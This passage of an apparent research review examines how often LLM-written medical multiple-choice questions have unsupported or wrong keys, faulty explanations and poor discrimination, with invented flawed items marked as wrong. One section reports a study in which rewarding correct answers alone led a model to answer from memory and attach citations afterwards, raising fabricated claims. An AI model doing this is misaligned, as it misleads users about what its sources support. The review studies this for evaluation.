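Dropping a single word from the source can leave the keyed answer unsupported. The metformin notes in the previous section advise against *starting* the drug at an eGFR between 30 and 45, but leave it to doctors to decide whether a patient already taking it should continue. A model that drops "starting" might write about a man who has taken metformin for years, whose eGFR has fallen to 40, and mark "Stop it" as the key. A reviewer who looks for "not recommended" and "45" will find both in the notes, even though the notes do not support the key. Medical rules often contain conditions that are just as easy to drop, such as "in adults", "unless pregnant" or "if the first treatment fails".

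When a search picks the passage, it may return text that is on the right subject but does not answer the question. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested a system that searched the online reference Radiopaedia several times for each question and compiled a report. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for only 48 of 104 questions. A single wrong or off-topic statement ruled the material out, so some of what was retrieved for the other 56 may still have been useful.

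Cutting documents into chunks can also produce a keyed answer that seems to follow from the chunk but contradicts the full document. For example, if a guideline's list of reasons to withhold a drug runs past the end of a chunk, the next chunk will contain the last few conditions without their heading, and the model could take them for reasons to give the drug.

A model can produce a good answer from memory without the right passage. In July and August 2025, Wind and colleagues tested how well 25 models answered questions. On the 56 questions where the models were given irrelevant material, GPT-5 got 47 right, OpenAI's o3 got 45, and the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, got 22. A strong model writing a quiz from the wrong page would probably produce many keys that are true but not supported by that page. Unsupported keys may therefore be less harmful but harder to notice when a better model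 writes them.

A correct answer can also lack support because the course material has a gap. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) describes a tutoring system for university courses outside medicine. The researchers tested it with questions based on each course's learning objectives, whether or not the course documents covered them. When the documents had nothing on an objective, the system could give a correct answer that its sources did not support. The researchers suggest using such answers to find gaps in the material. Medical teachers could do the same, since an unsupported keyed answer on a listed objective may mean that the lecture notes need more on that objective.

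Supplying the right text does help. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without access to a German guideline on oral and maxillofacial surgery. Access cut the rate of what the researchers call content-level hallucination from 42% to 4%, and from 40% to 4% in a pilot with 20 questions on a second guideline. An automated judge rated the answers. The models were again answering questions rather than writing them. A quiz writer also has to write distractors, so the 4% cannot be assumed to apply to generated items.

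Those distractors are a weak point in the *ECG-LLM* prompt, which takes the key from the context but tells the model to make up the other options. Suppose the context explains that high blood potassium produces tall, peaked T waves, one of the waves on an electrocardiogram, and lists no other effects. A model following the prompt might write:

> Which change on the electrocardiogram can high blood potassium cause?
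>
> - A. Tall, peaked T waves
> - B. Prominent U waves
> - C. Widened QRS complexes
> - D. Delta waves

The keyed answer is A, which the context supports. But high potassium can also widen the QRS complex, the large spike in the middle of each heartbeat's trace, so C is also correct. A model that is better at inventing plausible distractors may be more likely to write one that is correct.

The researchers acknowledge that the incorrect options in their set might be "occasionally correct". They used Llama 3.3 70B for the writing, partly because its text kept to the context according to AlignScore, a program that rates whether one text agrees with another. Such a check suits the key but is less useful for a distractor like C, which the context neither supports nor contradicts. A medical expert reviewed and corrected 534 of the multiple-choice questions, but the researchers do not say how many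 corrections the expert made.

The context in this project could be up to ten chapters, or an estimated 50,000 tokens. That should make it easier to avoid distractors that are true than in ClinIQLink, where the model had one paragraph. A chapter on electrolytes would probably mention the widened QRS complex, and it might also link U waves to *low* potassium, in which case the text would rule out B. A prompt could ask for distractors that the text rules out instead of invented ones.

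In a negative question, the distractors come from the source passage instead of the key, and the only support for the key is that the passage doesn't mention it. Suppose the notes list cough, high potassium and swelling of the face as side effects of ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs. The model writes a question about which of four options is *not* a side effect, using those three as distractors and dizziness as the key. The notes don't mention dizziness, but they don't rule it out either, and ACE inhibitors can cause it.

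Some evidence suggests that models find inverse questions difficult, though it mostly concerns answering questions rather than writing them. In a second experiment, Colelough and colleagues had eight models answer the ClinIQLink questions. They report 6% to 9% more hallucinations on inverse questions across the benchmark, but elsewhere in the paper they give a difference of up to six percentage points. In one case, a model was asked which tuberculosis drug was unsafe for people who also have HIV, and its answer conflicted with the reference answer about isoniazid.

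The writing experiment does not show the same pattern. Inverse short-answer questions had 13 flags per 100, the same as ordinary ones, and inverse multi-hop questions had slightly fewer than their ordinary counterparts. None of the inverse formats was multiple choice, so the study did not measure how often the source fails to support the keyed answer to a "which is not" item.

### Newer models and quizzes from uploaded notes

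There seems to be no published figure for how often the source supports the keyed answer in medical quizzes written by the leading models of late 2026. Even studies that give the model a source usually don't measure this. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Multiple-Choice Questions for Ophthalmology Education* (Gholami, Mummert and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o excerpts from a 13-volume textbook series by the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Ten ophthalmologists rated 64 generated items and 57 human-written ones for construction, clarity, clinical relevance, how well the right answer stood out from the distractors, and suitability for trainees. They did not rate whether the excerpt supported the keyed answer.

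The study would have been a good opportunity to check whether the excerpts supported the keyed answers, because the model wrote ten new items at a time from a prompt that also contained one to five sample questions from the academy's question bank. A keyed answer could therefore come from the excerpt, a sample question or the model's training. One generated item, on the inheritance of a childhood form of glaucoma, duplicated a question in the bank.

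Reviews of the field also don't measure whether the source passage supports the keyed answer. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, by Nanji, Lakhani and colleagues, combined studies published up to November 2024. Its outcomes were relevance, clarity, correctness, distractor quality, difficulty and two measures of discrimination. A keyed answer that is correct but absent from the passage would still count as correct.

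*VietMed-MCQ* (2026), which describes 3,190 generated questions on traditional Vietnamese medicine, comes somewhat closer to measuring source support. One medical expert and four students reviewed a sample of 500 and judged whether each key was accurate according to the field's canonical texts. The 12% that fell short included items with factual errors or several correct answers. In this subject, a correct answer is largely one that agrees with the texts, so a factually wrong key is more likely to also lack support than in, say, cardiology. Still, the canonical text may not be the passage that the model had in its prompt. An automatic filter had also removed weaker items before the review, so the raw drafts were probably worse.

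*Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) reports a small check of questions whose source was a medical image rather than a passage. Experts accepted 14 of 15 questions and rated their grounding in the image 3.46 out of 4 on average. They rejected the other question because its brain scan had too little contrast to interpret. All 15 had already passed a verifier, and a sample this small would often include no badly grounded questions even if one in ten were badly grounded.

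ChatPDF, an early tool for questioning uploaded documents, did much worse. In 2023, *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Chat Generative Pre-trained Transformer (ChatGPT)* used it, running on GPT-3.5, to write 40 questions from eight dermatology articles. The study judged 16 questions fit for trainees, five inaccurate, nine vague or unclear and ten too simple. It did not separate inaccurate questions that contradicted the article from those that repeated it wrongly or went beyond it. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

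A more recent example from data science shows that a model can miss the answer even with the material in its prompt. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), the teachers usually had to generate at least 15 multiple-choice questions to get five good ones. One rejected question had no option containing the answer that students had learned in the lecture, and others used concepts missing from the course material. About two thirds of the questions failed to meet the teachers' objectives, but those objectives covered more than whether the material supported the answer, so the share of unsupported answers could be much lower.

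Many students and teachers now use NotebookLM, a Google tool that writes summaries, podcasts and quizzes from documents they upload. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tells its students and staff that the tool prevents hallucinations "by only referencing the documents you upload", but its page gives no measurements to support this. Drawing only on uploaded documents should make unsupported keys less common, but it would not stop a model from dropping a condition or misreading a table. Distractors also remain a risk, because the tool has to find or invent the wrong options.

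*Artificial Intelligence from Google Environment for Effective Learning Assessment* describes six tests of 15 multiple-choice questions each, which NotebookLM wrote from PDFs, web slides and YouTube videos. The researchers gave the tests to undergraduates, calculated item statistics and asked the students what they thought. Such data are unlikely to reveal a keyed answer that is true but missing from the source material, since well-informed students will get the question right anyway.

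The most relevant check of NotebookLM so far comes from an economics course in London, described in *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026). A lecturer uploaded slides, readings and assessment guidance, and had the tool write study guides with comprehension questions and model answers. A teaching assistant compared every output with the documents, including whether the documents justified the quiz answers, and changed the prompt or regenerated any part that was vague or did not fit the course. Dang and Nguyen describe the first drafts as usable but not fit to release. They do not say how many quiz answers failed the check, or how many of the problems concerned terminology or level.

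## How often is the keyed answer medically wrong?

Published error rates for medical items written by language models range from below 1% to 45% across the 71 studies reviewed by Kıyak and colleagues. The range is wide partly because researchers define errors differently. If an error means a keyed answer that is wrong or no better than another option, the study that probably produced the lowest rate gives about 6% to 8% for GPT-4 in 2023, and the one that probably produced the highest gives 40% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025. The 40% figure comes from only 20 items, and newer models have since surpassed both GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

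### The two ends of the range

A web guide to the same evidence, AI MedEd Observatory's *What can AI do for generating MCQs?* (2026), says the range covers "factual or content" errors, which could include a wrong key, a second correct option or a false statement in the stem. The two ends of the range probably come from two published studies with closely matching figures.

The higher rate matches the one in Dal (2025), *Evaluation of artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery internship education*. Dal gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic, early 2025) the main topics of a fifth-year placement in thoracic surgery and asked for 20 items with five options each and an answer key. The prompt included no source passage or instructions about difficulty or style. A panel of thoracic surgeons (three according to the methods, four according to the abstract) judged the items independently, then agreed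 on a verdict for each.

The panel found fault with nine of the 20 items (45%). In three, the model had marked the wrong option although the right one was there. Three more had two correct options, and two contained medical inaccuracies and had no correct option. The ninth had a small mistake that did not affect the answer. Both items on lung cancer were faulty, as were three of the four on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. With so few items, the true rate of key errors for this model and prompt could be from about 20% to 60%.

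The lower rate matches the one in *Advantages and pitfalls in utilizing artificial intelligence for crafting medical examinations* (2023). In March and April 2023, Klang, Portugez and colleagues had GPT-4 write 210 items, the number in Israel's licensing examination, modelled on an existing examination. Five specialists, each from a different field, reviewed the items without knowing that a model had written them. They replaced one item, or 0.5%, because its answer was completely mistaken. Another 13 had more than one possible answer, because the stem lacked clinical information or the options were too similar.

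| What the reviewers found | GPT-4, 210 items (Klang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 20 items (Dal) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked answer wrong | 1 (0.5%) | 5 (25%) |
| More than one correct answer | 13 (6.2%) | 3 (15%) |
| Any fault | about 15% | 9 (45%) |

The 0.5% also seems to leave out two wrong keys that Klang and colleagues print among their examples. One item asks for the most common cause of anaemia in children and marks physiological anaemia as correct, but that is a normal dip in red blood cells that affects newborns. The correct answer, iron deficiency, was one of the distractors. The other item asks about a childhood condition and gives the key as Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder that usually begins in adulthood. Neither can be the one error counted in the 0.5%, which was in surgery. They may be among the 13 items with several possible answers, or they may be additional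 errors.

If all of these count as key errors, 14 to 16 of the 210 items have one. The surgical item is doubtful, for a reason explained below, and the total could be 13 without it. This count shrinks the gap between the two studies from ninetyfold to about sixfold.

Even the lower rate matters to a student who practises often. If 7% of items have a key error and the errors occur independently, the chance that a 20-item quiz contains at least one is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance would be about 10%.

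### The same items under different definitions

*Large language models for generating medical examinations*, a systematic review, lists one of GPT-4's 210 items in a single study as invalid for an examination, 12 (5.7%) as having an inaccurate or wrong question, and 14 (about 7%) as having a wrong answer or an alternative one. The study's error rate could be any of these figures, or the 15% of items that needed some revision, depending on how error is defined.

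Not all of these faults affect the key. One GPT-4 item described a 38-year-old woman with "postmenopausal bleeding", and the reviewers changed her age to 58. The stem was implausible, but the item still tested the treatment of an abnormal womb lining. Another item offered ectopic pregnancy and a ruptured ovarian cyst as possible causes of a man's abdominal pain. A student could rule out both without knowing much medicine, but the key was unaffected. The 15% also includes duplicate items, items on overrepresented topics and one item that misspelled "GI tract" as "GI track".

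Some verdicts depend on where the reviewer works. The Israeli specialists objected to an item about a child with a bull's-eye rash, fever and joint pain because it did not mention travel to a region where Lyme disease is common. A reviewer in Connecticut, where the disease is common, would probably have accepted it. Counting the item as an error is reasonable for an Israeli examination, but the resulting error rate would not apply to an American one.

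The number of reviewers probably matters too. Dal had a panel discuss every item, while Klang and colleagues seem to have had one specialist for each subject. A second specialist might have found more faults or disputed some of those reported.

### A "wrong" key that was right

The surgical item behind the 0.5% ran roughly as follows:

> A 45-year-old woman's left leg is red, swollen and painful. An ultrasound scan shows a clot blocking the superficial femoral vein. Which treatment should she have first?
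>
> - A. An operation to remove the clot
> - B. Anticoagulants
> - C. Compression stockings
> - D. Raising the leg

GPT-4 marked option B, an anticoagulant, as the correct answer. The researchers called this incorrect, saying that anticoagulants are for clots in deep veins and that a clot in a superficial vein calls for anti-inflammatory drugs. They replaced option B with an anti-inflammatory drug and made that the key.

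The "superficial femoral vein" is an old name for part of the femoral vein, which is a deep vein. Anticoagulants are the standard treatment for a clot there, so GPT-4 was right. The correction made the keyed answer wrong and removed the right answer from the options. A student who learned from the revised item could undertreat a clot that might travel to the lungs.

The original key would be defensible even if the clot were in a superficial vein. *Common Practice in the Treatment of Superficial Vein Thrombosis* cites randomised trials in which about six weeks of lower-dose anticoagulants was effective and safe, and reports that this treatment is recommended for most patients with such clots.

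The best-known low error rate depends on a mistaken verdict about this item, and two wrong keys in the same study went uncounted, though one item does not show that reviewers are usually wrong. Reviewer mistakes are hard to detect from published results because many papers give only totals. According to AI MedEd Observatory, nearly half of the 71 studies relied on expert review alone and never gave the items to students. Student answers could have exposed some disputed items, since strong students would probably have chosen anticoagulants in the original version, although their answers would not establish what is medically correct.

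### The model, the subject and the prompt

Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out almost two years after GPT-4, yet its rate of key errors in this comparison was about six times as high. This is weak evidence about the models themselves, because almost everything else differed as well. GPT-4 had a whole examination to imitate and a prompt that asked for items at the same level of difficulty, whereas Claude had a list of topics.

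The share of GPT-4's items with problems also varied by field. It was highest in surgery, at up to 30%, followed by 20% in gynaecology and 10% in both paediatrics and internal medicine. Every psychiatry item passed, and the overall figure was 15%. These percentages cover all kinds of problem, so they do not show whether wrong keys were especially common in surgery.

Harder questions may also be more likely to contain major errors. Dal's panel rated difficulty from 1 to 4 and found major errors in both items at level 4, three of eight at level 3 and three of ten at level 2. These numbers are small, but there is a plausible explanation. When a model writes a question around a fact it can recall reliably, the key will usually be right. The key is more likely to be wrong if the model invents a complicated patient first, because it must then work out the best treatment, which is itself a hard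 question.

Models still differ greatly in how well they answer such questions. In *Medmarks*, models averaged 78% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing examination, but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, which has harder specialist questions with around ten options each. The models tested include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as well as much smaller ones, so the best models score higher than these averages. Leading models in late 2026 probably write fewer wrong keys than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the two counts above don't show how many fewer.

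### Rates measured after filtering

An error rate also depends on whether anyone removed the worst items before the errors were counted. In *Pushing the boundaries of generative AI* (2026), Gemini and Copilot produced 335 items from two virtual patient cases, and AI tools then picked the 56 they judged best. An error rate for those 56 would reflect both the writing and the selection, so it would not show how often a question straight from a chatbot is wrong.

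People do similar filtering. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* reports that a human selected which generated items went into the test.

Suppose a model writes 300 items and 30 have the wrong keyed answer. A teacher keeps the best 50, one of which has the wrong keyed answer. The model's error rate is 10%, which matters to a student practising alone, and the examination's is 2%, which matters to a school that will review every item anyway. Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, point out that much of the research concerns raw output or expert ratings, although educators edit drafts before using them.

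Selection can also leave wrong keys in place. A teacher who skims 300 items for the clearest and most realistic ones may not check the medicine in each, and an item with a wrong key can still be clear. The selected items would then be clearer and more realistic, but the rate of wrong keys would be almost unchanged.

### Why good ratings say little about keys

*The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, the most ambitious attempt to pool the evidence, found GPT-4 close to human writers on measures other than the correctness of keyed answers. It is a network meta-analysis, which can compare several writers even when no single study tested them all against each other. It covers 15 studies published up to November 2024, only five of which compared generated items with human-written ones.

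The analysis converted the reviewers' ratings to a ten-point scale. A negative difference means that the model scored below the human writers:

| Rating | GPT-4 minus human (95% confidence interval) | Llama 2 minus human (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | −0.13 (−0.44 to 0.18) | −0.76 (−1.27 to −0.25) |
| Clarity | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.10) | −1.21 (−1.60 to −0.82) |
| Distractor quality | −0.10 (−0.24 to 0.04) | −1.50 (−2.03 to −0.97) |

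The differences for GPT-4 are tiny, and all three intervals include zero. Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, did clearly worse. But each comparison includes only two studies, and the researchers rate the certainty of every result as very low. One of the two studies, a 2023 comparison of 50 generated items with 50 human-written ones, apparently used GPT-3.5, although the meta-analysis lists it as GPT-4.

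Even a precise result on these scales would give little information about wrong keys. The anaemia item is relevant to paediatrics and easy to understand, so it could score well on relevance and clarity despite its wrong key. A wrong key can even raise the score for distractor quality, because reviewers usually reward plausible distractors, and a correct answer listed as a distractor is very plausible.

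Averages also hide rare, serious faults. If 5% of a model's items had wrong keys and reviewers took two points off each of those items, its average would fall by only 0.1 points. GPT-4's difference on distractor quality was the same size, and the analysis could not distinguish it from zero. A teacher reading the table would think the model was as good as human writers, even though students would learn something false from one item in 20.

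The raters' expertise also matters. Most of the 15 studies used panels of medical specialists, but three used experts in medical education, who may judge wording well but not know the best treatment for a rare skin disease. Only two had panels with both kinds of qualification.

The meta-analysis pooled one outcome closer to this question, the share of items that panels judged correct. Across four studies, it was 73% (95% confidence interval 57% to 87%). The items came from GPT-3.5 and Bard, an early Google chatbot, and there was no human comparison. The other 27% is therefore some evidence about models from 2023, but it cannot show whether people would have done better.

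### How often do human writers get the key wrong?

Human-written items have defective keys too, but a firm rate is hard to find. In Dal's study, a thoracic surgeon wrote a second set of 20 items on the same curriculum, and the same panel found no errors in it, compared with eight key errors in the model's items. This result does not establish that specialists almost never make mistakes, because a writer with a true error rate of 14% would produce 20 faultless items about one time in 20. Dal also does not report whether the panel knew which set a person had written, and reviewers who know that an item came from a chatbot may look harder for faults.

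Klang and colleagues say that the examination they gave GPT-4 as a template had none of the inaccuracies found in the generated items, but they do not describe a blind review of it. It was a finished examination that had probably been checked before any student saw it, while GPT-4's items were first drafts. The human-written questions may therefore have already had the kind of review that GPT-4's items first received in the study.

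In human-written items from outside such studies, the physician reviewer for *Medmarks* found faults in the wording and in some of the answers, besides the missing images mentioned earlier. One published example, from a collection of Indian medical entrance examinations and mock tests called MedMCQA, begins "HIV can" and offers four endings. At least two are true of the virus, that it crosses the blood-brain barrier and that it is an RNA virus, but only the first fits the grammar. Another example asks when "blockers" are indicated, presumably meaning beta-blockers, and a third has only the letters A to D as its options.

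Some of these faults may have arisen when someone copied the questions into a dataset, rather than in the original exams. Not every objection from the physician means the keyed answer is wrong. One item from CareQA, a set of healthcare examination questions, describes a diabetic patient with a large, infected swelling near the anus and dead skin over it. The physician accepted the keyed answer, surgical drainage, but wrote that the patient should also have antibiotics. Drainage is still better than the other three options, so the keyed answer is correct by the single-best-answer standard.

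The physician's review gives examples but no count, so there is no percentage to compare with the model's. *Medmarks* also reports that, on its open-ended questions, some newer models used as graders could use their medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers.

A fairer test would follow the blind procedure of the school reading study described earlier, using first drafts from both doctors and a current model on the same topics. It would also need roughly 600 items from each, rather than 20, to tell a 2% rate of wrong keyed answers from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence.

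## Are the explanations correct, and do they justify the answer?

A good explanation shows how the facts in the stem lead to the key and gives a true reason for rejecting each distractor. Any source it cites must contain what the explanation attributes to it.

An explanation can read well and still fail. Here is an invented item of the kind a model might write:

> A 24-year-old man has widespread hives, a wheeze and a blood pressure of 75/40 mmHg ten minutes after eating peanuts. Which drug should he have first?
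>
> - A. Intramuscular adrenaline
> - B. Intravenous chlorphenamine, an antihistamine
> - C. Intravenous hydrocortisone
> - D. Nebulised salbutamol
>
> Key: B. In anaphylaxis, histamine widens the blood vessels, makes them leak and narrows the airways. Chlorphenamine blocks histamine and so treats the cause. Hydrocortisone takes hours to work, and salbutamol opens the airways but does not raise the blood pressure. Adrenaline can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so doctors keep it for patients who do not respond.

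The right answer is A, and delaying adrenaline could kill this man. Yet most of the explanation is true. Histamine does have those effects, hydrocortisone is slow, and adrenaline can disturb the heart's rhythm. The explanation is wrong to claim that an antihistamine will reverse the collapse and that adrenaline should be held back, when doctors give it first. A citation might not expose these mistakes. A student who looked up the antihistamine in a guideline on anaphylaxis would find it mentioned, but for itching and hives once the patient is stable.

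A correct key can also come with a false explanation. In the metformin item used earlier, the key is to stop the drug at an eGFR of 26, because failing kidneys let it build up. Suppose the explanation wrongly says that metformin damages the kidneys. A student who believes this will get the item right, but might later withhold metformin from someone with healthy kidneys to protect them.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

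Tseng, Lu and colleagues (2025) made an early count of this fault in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations*. They gave GPT-4 the questions from a 2022 examination, using one prompt that asked for the answer alone and another that asked it to explain each option. Two doctors read the explanations and worked out which answer each one led to.

GPT-4 answered 209 of 476 questions correctly (43.9%), while two doctors who took the exam without preparing scored 70% and 78%. One reviewer judged GPT-4's explanation wrong for 69 of the 209 correct answers (33%) and right for 46 of the 267 wrong answers (17%).

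Because the answers and explanations came from separate prompts, these figures do not show that GPT-4 contradicted itself within a single reply. They are also close to what guessing would produce. Suppose a student knows a quarter of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. The student will get about 44% right, which was GPT-4's score, and three in seven of those right answers will be lucky. Asked again, with reasons this time, the student will argue for a wrong option in three quarters of the lucky cases, or 32% of all the right answers. (The same reasoning predicts right explanations for 25% of the wrong answers, rather more than the 17% observed, so the fit is rough.)

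If guessing is the main reason right answers come with wrong explanations, this should happen less often as models learn more. By the same calculation, a model that gets 95% of questions right would give a wrong explanation for only about 1% of its right answers.

Newer results are broadly in line with this. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models on Spain's January 2026 examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%). Anthropic's Claude Opus then judged the explanations for 238 of those correct answers, using a rubric that people had written:

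| Verdict on the explanation | Number of 238 |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 220 (92.4%) |
| Partly faithful | 15 (6.3%) |
| Unfaithful, although the answer was correct | 2 (0.8%) |
| Unverifiable | 1 (0.4%) |

Claude Opus found a false statement in only two of the explanations, but the sample is small, so the actual error rate could be as high as 3%.

No clinician checked these verdicts. A second judge, Claude Sonnet, agreed only moderately with the first, Claude Opus (kappa 0.42). If both judges called about 92% of the explanations faithful, they would have agreed on roughly 91% of them, compared with 85% by chance. They would then have disagreed on about as many explanations as Claude Opus faulted. The overall rate may still be about right, but it is unclear which explanations were unfaithful. Claude Opus accepted 58 of 60 explanations in medicine and 50 of 59 in nursing. The rubric may account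 for some of that gap, because the researchers had written it for a physician examiner.

Human reviewers found more errors in another study, though they read different responses. In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues questioned GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in October 2025 and asked them to explain their reasoning. Two examiners looked for false, invented or unsupported medical statements in every response that was not fully correct. Any number of the options could be true, so one misjudged option was enough to send a response for review. The examiners found such statements in 11% to 20% of all responses, depending on the model and the examination. They did not check fully correct responses for such statements, so these rates are minimums.

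The two studies suggest that false explanations occur mostly with wrong answers. When a model writes an item and gets the answer wrong, the key is wrong and the explanation is likely to be wrong too. Among 253 incorrect answers from several models in the Spanish study, Claude Opus classified 99 as gaps in knowledge, 68 as faulty reasoning and only four as hallucination. A student looking for obvious inventions would probably miss most of these errors. Tseng and colleagues say that verifying GPT-4's responses required more time and deeper professional knowledge than the questions themselves did.

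### Citations that do not support the claim

An explanation can be true and still cite a document that does not support it. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) show in *MedAgent-R1* how training can make this more common. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then answer a medical question with a list of claims and numbered citations.

The researchers first trained the model on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One version received its main reward for a correct answer regardless of its citations, while another received that reward only if the cited documents supported every claim.

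GPT-5.5 judged the citations on 800 existing questions. A claim counted as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its cited documents supported it, so a "fabricated" claim could still be true.

| System | Correct answers | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers alone | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers with supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% |
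| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers nearly doubled its fabrication rate, while its accuracy rose. The researchers concluded that this version answered from memory and added citations afterwards. To test this, they replaced the documents it had found with documents about other questions. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 points for the version that also had to support its claims.

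Two physicians checked 300 of the cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of them. The disagreements were mostly about small inferences. For example, an explanation might claim that an eGFR of 72 requires no dose change and cite a document that only advises against the drug at an eGFR below 30. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. Explanations for students need these inferences, so the strict count probably overstates the problem slightly for teaching.

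These figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The researchers found the same pattern in a model twice the size, but did not test the method on the largest ones. The experiment does show that a model can score higher on medical questions without giving better citations. The version with the worst citations scored higher than the model it started from, so a teacher choosing between the two by examination results would have picked it.

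### Explanations written with new items

All of these models explained existing questions. A model that writes a new question often gives the answer first, so its explanation has to fit that answer.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, tested something close to this by telling GPT-4 the correct answer to each question and asking why it was better than the other options. Raters with a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare scored 30 of the explanations, apparently on a five-point scale. The explanations averaged 4.61 for relevance and 4.45 for correctness, but only 3.35 for completeness, meaning whether they convincingly justified every option as right or wrong. So even when given the right answer, the model was weak at explaining why the other options were wrong. Eleven automatic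 scores, most of which compared the explanation with one written by an expert, could not replace the raters. All eleven correlated negatively with completeness, though with 30 explanations most of those correlations could be chance.

The researchers always supplied the correct answer, whereas a model writing its own item may have chosen a wrong one. A request to explain why B is best presupposes that B is best. It would be useful to know how often a current model given a wrong key points out the error, and how often it produces an argument like the one for chlorphenamine.

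Most studies of newly written items have not rated the explanations, including the network meta-analysis, the thoracic surgery study and the ophthalmology study described earlier. There is therefore no good estimate of how often the explanation is wrong or does not justify the answer when a model writes the whole item.

The rate of faulty explanations is at least as high as the rate of key errors, as long as the explanations cover all the options. No explanation can soundly justify a wrong key, and if two options are equally good, an explanation that rejects one of them must give a bad reason. Explanations that support correct keys with false reasons or bad citations add to the total.

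### What students learn from wrong answers

Students can learn false facts from ordinary multiple-choice tests even when the key is right, because they read several wrong options and sometimes choose one. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, had people take a multiple-choice test and later answer general knowledge questions without options, with a warning not to guess. Earlier testing helped a lot overall. But the more wrong options people had read, the smaller the benefit and the more often they gave a wrong option as their later answer.

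This also happens with real examination questions. In *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*, undergraduates and high school students answered retired questions from American university admission tests in biology, chemistry and history. In three experiments, answering the questions improved the students' later answers on the same facts, but they sometimes gave distractors as answers. The researchers attribute such errors to students choosing a wrong option and then believing it was correct.

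In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues tested people straight after studying and again a week later. Both the benefit and the harm were smaller after a week but had not disappeared.

Weaker students seem to be at greater risk. *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder* (Butler, Marsh and colleagues, 2006) found that extra distractors improved later performance when people had answered nearly everything correctly on the first test, and harmed it when they had scored lower. A medical student using a chatbot to practise a new topic is more likely to be among the lower scorers.

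Correct feedback makes people less likely to learn wrong answers from a multiple-choice test. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, people read passages and took a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. Both kinds of feedback led to more correct answers and fewer answers taken from the distractors on a later test without options.

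When the key is wrong, feedback becomes a source of error. Suppose two students answer the anaphylaxis item. One chooses chlorphenamine and is marked correct. This student is in much the same position as participants in the experiments who chose a distractor and got no feedback, except that the key and explanation now confirm the mistake. The other student correctly chooses adrenaline, is marked wrong, and reads a four-sentence explanation of why adrenaline was wrong. None of these experiments included a student whose correct answer was marked wrong.

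False feedback seems likely to do more harm than an uncorrected distractor, since the experiments show that people change their answers in response to feedback. However, medical students encounter important facts many times, in lectures, on wards and in other question banks, so a student who already knows how to treat anaphylaxis may conclude that the chatbot is wrong. The danger is probably greatest for facts that a student has just encountered and will not see again soon.

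Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007), in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, concluded that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm of learning some false facts. This may well also hold for practice sets with a few wrong keys, because most of their feedback is still correct. But the conclusion concerns the ordinary effects of distractors, and a set with many wrong keys could do more harm than good. To test this directly, researchers could put some deliberately wrong keys and explanations into a practice set, question students on the same facts a week later without answer options, and then correct the errors. They could use facts with no bearing on patient care, so that any student who missed the correction would not endanger patients.

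## Do the questions separate stronger from weaker students?

Model-written items had lower discrimination than human-written items in three of seven comparisons, higher discrimination in one, and did not clearly differ in the other three. The most recent comparison used the newest model and found one of the widest gaps, even though educators had edited every item.

### Edited items in a test for family doctors

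Between January and April 2026, Sze and colleagues tested 73 doctors in Singapore who were preparing for a national family medicine examination. Educators wrote one question on each of 30 topics, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 drafted another on each topic from the same sample question and writing guidance. The educators then edited each generated question once, checking the medicine, local guidelines, wording, answer key and distractors. The doctors answered all 60 questions in random order without knowing which ones ChatGPT had drafted.

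| Result | ChatGPT-5.1, edited | Educators |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 30 | 19.1 | 21.1 |
| Mean difficulty index | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Items with a difficulty index between 0.25 and 0.75 | 18 | 13 |
| Mean discrimination (corrected point-biserial) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Items with discrimination of 0.30 or more | 2 | 4 |
| Items with negative discrimination | 6 | 3 |
| Reliability, KR-20 (95% confidence interval) | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.56) | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.73) |

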